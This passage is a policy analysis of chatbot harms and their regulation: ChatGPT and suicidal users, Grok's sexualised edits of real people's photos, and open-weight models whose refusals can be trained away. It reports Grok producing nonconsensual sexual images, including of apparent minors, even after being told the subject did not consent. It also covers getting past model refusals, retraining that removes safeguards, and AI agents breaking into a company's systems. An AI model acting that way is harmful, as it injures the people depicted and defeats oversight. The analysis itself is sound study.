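Thubron reports that OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, but relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later. To enforce a rule for minors, the company has to know which users are under 18, so in January 2026 it introduced age prediction, which estimates this from account details and patterns of use. Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers can prove their age, for example with a selfie, but teenagers it mistakes for adults get the adult version and have little reason to report the error.

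By October 2025 GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as OpenAI's standard model. That month OpenAI went beyond a post-hoc fix by retraining GPT-5 to recognise distress and respond better to it.

OpenAI then invited adults to nominate a friend or relative whom it may notify if both its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 7 May 2026). This is a more substantial response than repeating a helpline number, although users have to choose the contact beforehand.

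Of the available fixes, safety summaries most directly address long conversations, because they carry earlier signs of risk forward for the model to consider. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI found that the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistake could lead the model to treat a novelist as suicidal or to overlook a user who is suicidal.

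A later lawsuit raises doubts about how much these repairs had achieved by spring 2026. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's allegation that three months of conversations with ChatGPT, which began with questions about Stoic philosophy, reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. ChatGPT allegedly had information that he was 15. Twenty-three days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and his parents say nobody alerted them.

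No court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, age prediction would have added little, because Mathias's age was already in the conversations. His father told reporters that the family had felt he was safe and had not worried. Parents who feel that way may never set up parental controls.

### What OpenAI's figures can and cannot show

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how often users show signs of a crisis and how well the retrained model responds. An automated grader measured compliance with OpenAI's guidelines in more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind.

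| Sign of risk | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Compliance of the earlier GPT-5 | Compliance of the retrained GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers users whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible planning or intent. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share had stayed the same, it would equal about 1.35 million people a week.

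It is tempting to multiply this number by the 9% of test conversations in which the retrained model failed, and conclude that ChatGPT fails about 120,000 suicidal people a week. But OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The overall failure rate is

*h* × *f*₁ + (1 − *h*) × *f*₂,

where *h* is the share of real conversations as difficult as those in the test, *f*₁ is the failure rate in difficult conversations and *f*₂ is the rate in the others. The test gives 9% for *f*₁ but says nothing about *h* or *f*₂. Suppose *f*₂ is 0.1%. If 5% of real conversations are difficult, the overall rate is about 0.55%, or 7,400 failures among 1.35 million people with one conversation each. If half are difficult, it is about 4.6%, or 61,000 failures.

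OpenAI counts every answer that does not fully comply with its guidelines as a failure, which could include clumsy wording as well as dangerous advice. The 0.15% estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that a system looking for something so rare will flag some users who are not at risk.

A low average failure rate can understate the danger to someone who uses a chatbot repeatedly. At 0.55% per conversation, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent conversations is about 42%. Someone in a long crisis may easily have that many, and the failures are unlikely to be independent if the model stores memories of earlier conversations.

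The retraining probably improved the model. Clinicians who compared its answers with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations about suicide found 52% fewer undesirable ones. OpenAI also estimates that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations, a figure more relevant to the Raine case than the 91%. But OpenAI wrote the guidelines, chose the conversations and recruited the clinicians, who agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points may therefore depend on who is judging.

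Relative improvements should be reported alongside absolute figures. In August, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Two months later, it disclosed that the earlier GPT-5 had complied with OpenAI's guidelines in only 27% of the difficult test conversations involving psychosis and mania.

### Information orders and a California statute

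The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took the first binding action after the Raine suit. On 11 September 2025, 16 days after the suit was filed, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children. The orders did not require the companies to change their products.

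California's governor signed Senate Bill 243 on 13 October 2025, and it came into force on 1 January 2026, 128 days after the Raines sued. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services, and must publish the protocol's details. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

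The legislature was slower than the 128-day interval suggests. A state senator had introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after a mother in Florida sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The statute came into force more than 14 months after that earlier suit.

Much of what the statute requires resembles what OpenAI was already doing. ChatGPT had break reminders and crisis referrals before the law took effect, and according to OpenAI, Adam Raine received more than 100 referrals. The duty to prevent harmful content goes further, but a company can try to meet it with a classifier, and the law doesn't set a maximum error rate or require tests of long conversations. From July 2027, operators must also report their crisis referrals to the state each year and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts among users. This may eventually give outsiders better information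 than a company's own announcements.

### Lawsuits without a verdict

The Raines could sue OpenAI without waiting for a chatbot statute because product liability and negligence laws already existed. Those laws can also apply to a death in April 2025, while a statute taking effect in 2026 generally cannot. OpenAI therefore faced lawsuits before it was subject to chatbot legislation, but a lawsuit does not establish liability.

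On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined 12 suits against OpenAI into one proceeding and paused them until another judge could take charge (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Combining the cases avoids inconsistent rulings and repeated work, but it made the oldest case wait for newer ones. By 1 December 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits and the court had still not decided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

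Whether a chatbot is a product or a service matters because strict product liability can make a company pay for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which would leave the families to rely on claims such as negligence. In the Florida case against Character Technologies, a federal judge let claims about defective design go ahead in May 2025. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the judge treated the chatbot as a product, while the defence-minded *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, on Mondaq, says the ruling left the question open. The parties settled before a trial could resolve it.

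Claims about design could lead to more than another filter, because the plaintiffs object to features a filter wouldn't remove: ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its imitation of human empathy and its tendency to prolong conversations. They also have a recent precedent from social media. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that in June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube, partly because there was evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content. Meta expects to overturn the ruling on appeal.

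The comparison with social media is limited because a chatbot's design produces its words, which makes it hard to separate a defect in ChatGPT's personality from the sentences that express it. The families must also prove that the design caused each death, which is difficult when a person had several sources of distress. People who suffered delusions without physical injury may face another obstacle, since a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against a gambling company for lack of such injury.

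*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety. Florida had sued in June. A company could answer such a complaint by toning down its advertising without changing the chatbot. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the eight states also want financial penalties and a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Such a ban would go far beyond a filter, but it has little to do with how ChatGPT should respond to a suicidal teenager.

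Damages would give OpenAI a strong reason to prevent further deaths but let it choose the method, and it might well choose the cheapest. A court order could be more specific. The Habib family wants OpenAI to keep children off ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe for them. That would require outside evidence, which neither the FTC's orders nor the California statute demanded before a launch.

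## Grok and sexualised images of real people

In the last days of 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis, in sexual poses or undressed. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI (now SpaceXAI), the company that makes Grok. Grok posted many of the edited pictures publicly from its own X account. The pictures humiliated people as soon as they appeared, whereas instructions for making a weapon do no harm until someone uses them.

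X gave users a feature for altering real photos on 29 December, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Musk joined in at first, reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently in breach of its own usage policy, and that the French government had called some of its output "clearly illegal". This section therefore takes 29 December as the release date and 2 January as the day the failure became publicly known.

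### Counting the images

The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated over about 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, which scales up to about 3 million images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the CCDH's figure for sexualised images of children as 23,000, or one every 41 seconds.

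The CCDH's total of 3 million includes men and children as well as women. Its estimate for women alone was almost 2 million, which is close to the other total of 1.8 million.

The figure for children is less certain. If 23,000 of 4.6 million images showed children, the sample contained only about 100 images of children, and the true number could be between about 18,500 and 28,000 from sampling error alone. Mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen that range considerably. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the images as "at least" 23,000 items of child sexual abuse material, but the figure is a central estimate of sexualised images that probably show children, not a minimum count of illegal ones. Even the bottom of the range would be a very serious failure.

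Neither estimate shows how many of the people depicted had agreed to the pictures, because reviewers can tell from an image that it is sexualised but not whether the person consented. Grok's filters had the same problem.

### Three fixes and what they missed

On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. This presumably deterred some people and left a payment record of the others, but subscribers could still use it as before. The CCDH's sample ends at about the same date, so it cannot show how much the volume of images fell.

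On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. A reporter for The Verge then tested Grok with photos of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok removed his clothes for free in its app, in X's chatbot interface and on its website, where he did not need an account. X had applied the charge and the block to the public Grok account, but the same abilities remained available elsewhere.

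Reuters ran a larger test, in which nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves or colleagues, according to Gairola's *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (2026). Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on 3 February that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images, even after the reporters had told it that the person did not consent. The Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, noted that the public account was no longer producing such images in the same numbers.

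The fix of 14 January greatly reduced the public display of these images, which had made the abuse visible and easy to copy. But a user who obtained an image privately could still post it or send it to the victim's school or employer.

The third fix was blocking by country. X said in January that it would stop users from generating such pictures of real people where they are illegal. Ofcom, the British media regulator, reported in October that the standalone Grok service had also restricted images of real people in revealing attire after it intervened. SpaceXAI later stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content made with Grok's image tools.

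Blocking by country relies on internet addresses, which are weak evidence of where someone is because a virtual private network can make a user in Leeds appear to be in Texas. A block in Britain also restricts only what users there can make, so it doesn't protect a British woman whose photograph is edited by someone in a country without a block.

The patch time is 7 days to the charge and 12 days to the block on edits. Neither measure fully fixed the problem, since Reuters was still obtaining forbidden images when it published its results 32 days after the failure became known.

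### What a filter cannot see

Suppose someone uploads a holiday photo of a woman and asks for a version in a bikini. She may have uploaded it herself, or a former partner may have done so to humiliate her. The photo, the request and the finished image can be identical in both cases, so they don't reliably show whether she agreed. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor dropped intimate images from their list of harms that a model can detect.

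Establishing identity is nearly as difficult. Software can detect a face in a photo, but it cannot determine from the photo alone whether the face is the uploader's. It also cannot always distinguish a realistic portrait of a real person from one of a person invented by another program.

A company can avoid both questions by refusing every sexualised edit of a realistic photo. That would block some legitimate uses, such as a swimwear shop's advertising or an adult's joke about themselves. But it would do much less harm than a filter that withholds safety warnings, and people can edit such pictures in other ways.

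A filter's blocks would also be correct unusually often on Grok, because so many of the images were sexualised. Harmful requests to a chatbot are normally rare, so most of what even an accurate filter blocks is innocent. On Grok's account, however, The New York Times estimated that at least 41 of every 100 images were sexualised pictures of women. A hypothetical filter that caught 95% of those and wrongly blocked 5% of the rest would stop about 39 of the 41 and 3 of the other 59, so 93% of its blocks would be correct. Even a crude filter for sexualised edits, available on the first day, could have prevented most of these images.

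Grok's inability to see whether someone has consented also explains little about the two worst findings. In the Reuters test, reporters told Grok that the subjects had not consented, and it produced the images anyway. The other finding concerns children, for whom consent is irrelevant. Software may struggle to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, but a company can refuse to sexualise anyone who looks as if they might be under 18 and accept that some requests involving young adults will be wrongly refused.

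Vergnolle blames the company's priorities more than the technology. She cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. She also argues that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Some of her evidence comes from accusations in lawsuits, so the company's motive is less certain than the result. But the company reduced the large number of sexualised images within two weeks, which suggests that the earlier obstacle was not mainly technical.

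### Access blocks and open investigations

Indonesia acted first, blocking access to Grok on 10 January, eight days after the failure became known. Malaysia did the same a day later. Governments can block a chatbot quickly because they do not need to make a finding about filters or consent first, but a block also prevents harmless uses, and determined users can get round it with a virtual private network. Both governments restored access within about three weeks, after X promised further safeguards.

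Britain used a statute already in force, the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, opened an investigation on 12 January and sent legally binding requests for information the following week (Ofcom, 2026). In February it announced a behavioural audit, in which its researchers would test X and Grok from Ofcom-managed accounts and devices (Digital Policy Alert).

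Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding, which must come before any decision and gives X a chance to reply. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had also found that accounts without verified ages could see some pornography, a fault that had little to do with Grok and that X corrected immediately. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

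Ofcom defends its pace by saying that a fair process produces decisions that "stick". That argument has some force, since a court annulled the Italian fine against OpenAI. But someone whose picture Grok altered in January still had no ruling from Ofcom by the autumn.

Ofcom also had no power over part of the problem. The Act covers search services, services that publish pornography and services through which users encounter one another's content. When Grok's account posts an image on X, other users encounter it, so X's duties apply. When Grok makes the same image privately in its own app, the Act generally doesn't apply unless the image is pornographic, and even then the main duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore investigate the public posts, which X had already limited, but not the images that people were still generating privately.

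Other laws cover some of this gap. The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, because editing a person's photo involves processing personal data, and Ireland's regulator also began an inquiry. On 6 February, creating an intimate image of someone without their consent, or asking for one, became a crime in Britain. The offence applies to the user who types the request, and Parliament had passed the law before the Grok episode.

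The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced formal proceedings on 26 January. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok, and whether it submitted the special report required before a platform introduces a feature with a critical impact on its risks.

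X's failure to assess Grok's risks may be the easier breach to prove, because it doesn't depend on how many images a filter should have caught. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it. X could presumably dispute that for the standalone Grok app, but much less easily for the Grok account that posts on X. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December.

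In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Such a letter threatens a lawsuit but is not itself binding. Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok was still operating in the country with limited government intervention, although at the peak of this use people had used it thousands of times an hour to digitally undress others without their consent.

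### Removing images and banning tools

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, had already made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. It gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure for removing such images on request, so the removal duty did not yet apply when Grok was posting millions of pictures. The act also defines intimate images by nudity or sexual conduct, so it probably would not cover many of the bikini pictures.

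Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted and Ignored* that platforms now have 48 hours to remove such material in the United States and Britain, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. They object to relying on removal because it begins after the harm and depends on victims finding the images themselves. Their search of 200 websites linked 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Manipulated images of eight of the women were online at the time. They conclude that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, to which the strictest European duties do not apply.

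The EU's new ban targets the tools themselves. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 as part of an amendment to the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December. It prohibits placing on the market, or using, an AI system that generates realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of that person in sexually explicit activities, unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular image. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording. A second clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

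No filter can establish such consent from a photo and a request. A provider must either refuse all such images or collect proof of consent separately, for instance by matching the photo to a live picture of the user and letting people edit only themselves. The law lets providers sell a system that has "adequate technical safeguards" against such material, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*, but the word "adequate" leaves open how many forbidden images may still get through. The ban may also not cover some of the images that provoked it. One of the best-known Grok pictures showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini, which covers the parts that the law calls intimate. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

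The table gives the main public measures in order of date.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Days after 2 January | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia blocks Grok | 10 January | 8 | Access restored after promises from X |
| Malaysia blocks Grok | 11 January | 9 | Access restored after promises from X |
| Ofcom opens its investigation | 12 January | 10 | No provisional finding by 14 October |
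| California opens its investigation | 14 January | 12 | Cease-and-desist letter on 16 January |
| Commission opens DSA proceedings | 26 January | 24 | No decision by 3 December |
| US removal duty applies | 19 May | 137 | Platforms have 48 hours to remove reported images |
| EU ban applies | 2 December | 334 | Commission has questioned app stores, a search engine and Meta |

The legal response time is eight days, based on Indonesia's block. X took seven days to introduce its charge and 12 to block the edits. Regulators with existing powers opened cases almost as fast as Indonesia acted, but opening a case does not change a product, and none of the cases in the table has yet led to a penalty. The EU ban took 11 months, which is quick for legislation, partly because lawmakers could add it to an amendment already under way.

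Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. She has a good case on X, since the DSA already applied and sexual images of children were clearly illegal. Small sites are different, because the new ban covers them and the DSA's duties to assess and reduce risks do not. On the ban's first day, however, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that individuals can also enforce the ban directly in court, but a victim would first have to find out who runs the site.

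## Open-weight models, whose filters can be removed

X could change Grok's behaviour within days because Grok ran on servers that its owner controlled. By contrast, anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, then run it without its filters and train away its refusals. An output filter is therefore reliable only when the owner keeps the weights on its own machines and users reach the model over the internet.

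The developer of an open model also gives up the ability to monitor and suspend accounts or withdraw the model. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for everyone within hours, but no company can switch off copies on other people's computers. It can publish a safer version, but users can keep the old one, so releasing a patch doesn't ensure that it reaches everyone.

Safeguards did little to prevent two Chinese open models from performing hacking tasks when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past the refusals. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, it helped with offensive hacking without refusing. Users may not need to remove a model's safeguards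 if its developer added few.

### How far open models lag behind

The danger from an unfiltered model depends on what it can do, and the strongest models have so far been closed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. By this measure, open models were four months behind on average, or six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the leading one.

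AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models of February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

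| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show clearly whether the gap is closing. AISI's earlier tests put the lag in hacking at six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed by its measure, but it widened slightly by Epoch AI's measure of general ability. Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because companies with closed models don't release some of their best ones. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker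 than the best closed American models. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

Suppose a legislature required every hosted chatbot to block help with hacking. The rule would cover a new closed model with greater hacking ability. But if open-weight models continued to trail closed ones by four to seven months, a criminal could then download a model with much the same ability and run it without the filter. A rule that binds only hosted services therefore mainly delays misuse.

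The lag between hosted and open models may not leave enough time for further legislation. The EU's ban on undressing tools took 11 months, which is longer than any lag in the table. If a legislature waits until a danger appears in a hosted model, open models will probably have caught up before it passes a law.

The delay is still valuable. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. Many people will also keep using hosted chatbots because they are convenient, and the largest open models need far more computing power than a home computer has. But that hardware obstacle is temporary too, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year.

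### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The main technical alternative to filtering outputs is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. As a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used published science that is relevant to such threats but fairly harmless in itself.

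Their filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another LLM had compiled from about 24,000 relevant documents. More than 90% of documents passed. A classifier could then check the rest and keep those that only mentioned, say, a pathogen in passing. For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the total. In the shorter final phase, they compared the blocklist alone, which removed about 9% of documents, with the blocklist and classifier together, which removed 5%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

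The filtered models' ignorance was hard to measure. The standard multiple-choice exam on the subject has four options per question, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

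The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities when they tested the models on 53 subjects outside the filtered area, common sense and reading comprehension. They warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. The models were weaker than other open models of their size, so the result may not carry over exactly to a commercial product.

The more important test was whether retraining could restore the knowledge. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid another safeguard called circuit breaking. Businesses often retrain open models on their own documents, which would unintentionally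 remove some safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a later paper written partly by AISI researchers, estimates that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. Both groups, however, regard obtaining suitable text as a possible obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset family they relied on, including its exams, cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues say their estimate assumes the attacker already has the text.

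Filtering the training data should therefore stop a curious amateur, and it hinders a group without expert knowledge. It gives less protection once one capable person restores the knowledge and posts the altered model, because anyone can then download it. A shared universal jailbreak creates the same problem for a hosted model, but the company can respond with a patch.

### When the answer is in the prompt

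A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The models trained on filtered data did well on this open-book exam. An agent that can search the web could look up the information itself.

Circuit breaking, training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, made it hard for the model to use the summary. Combining the two safeguards worked better than either alone against several attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

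O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a project whose difficulty lies in understanding and combining many papers, because a capable model could help with that work.

Filtering the training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to lead into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise documents to learn a laboratory technique, while it can pick up a general tendency from almost any text. If they are right, filtering would do little to stop a chatbot from flattering people in crisis.

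### Results from 2026

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that filtering the training data is more robust than removing knowledge afterwards. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Performance on biology fell slightly.

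Rathi and Radford used their strictest word-level method to filter medical knowledge out of a model. After refusal training, it declined medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. This is surprising, because one might expect a model that knows no medicine to be bad at recognising medical questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that it had learned to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful.

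The protein experiment is less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on proteins instead of prose, after removing viral proteins from the training data. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at most tasks involving other proteins. In both this experiment and Rathi and Radford's, filtering had more effect on larger models. But retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The need for data would do little to stop an attacker here, because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

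In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and also periodically adjusted its parameters during training to make it worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining text as one protected by filtering alone. If the same gain applied to the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*, which nobody has shown, a $100 attack would cost about $2,000, which would deter more amateurs but hardly any organisation.

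None of these experiments tested a model nearly as large as the leading ones. The cost of reversing the filter rose with size in the protein models, so it could become a serious obstacle in much larger models. But it could also stay small compared with the value of a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

### Test before release, regulate use, or leave alone

The best argument for testing an open model before its release is that publishing the weights cannot be undone. The test would have to cover the model as attackers would alter it, as well as the version the developer publishes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists evaluation under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem, so a regulator could not simply adopt an established method.

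A national testing rule also has limited reach. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are Chinese, and a European or American rule could bind their business there without keeping their model weights off the internet. A review before release would matter most for open models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework, which reviews some closed models for hacking risks, apparently left open models out.

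Another approach is to regulate the companies that host open models and the people who use them. Companies such as Together and Fireworks run open models on their own servers and sell access, so a law could require them to filter and monitor as OpenAI does. This would cover many people who lack powerful hardware, but not anyone who runs a model privately. For private users, the law has to prohibit the harmful act itself, as Britain already does by making it an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent.

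Maiwald and colleagues also suggest controlling access to the most dangerous training data. Their models did not readily generalize from some virus families to others, so withholding a family's data could keep a model weak on that family. This would work best for data that is not yet public.

Opponents of special rules rely mainly on the marginal-risk argument, that a regulator should count only the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about pathogens and Anthropic's objection to the GAO's covert tests were both versions of it.

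Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do, is the right measure for a single model, but it depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, someone has a 1% chance of completing a harmful project with textbooks and a search engine, and a 1.2% chance with a new open model. The marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, which may be too little to justify a ban. But if ten successive models each add another 0.2 points, the chance triples to 3%, although no single release looked serious. A regulator should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed baseline from before open models existed.

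The other argument against special rules is that open models are useful. As AISI notes, an organisation can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, and can rely on it not to change or disappear. The privacy might matter to a hospital with confidential records, and the permanence to a business cut off from Fable 5. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, including *Deep Ignorance*, whose models are public. A costly licence for every release would fall hardest on universities and small companies and leave the market to a few large ones.

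The two sides also disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

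Evidence from October supports Papadatos's point about speed. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders could use the same model to find flaws, but they would still need time to deliver each fix to millions of computers. A requirement to test models before release seems justified for abilities of this kind. The marginal-risk argument is stronger for the great majority of open models, which are well behind the leading ones.

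### The EU's exemption for open models

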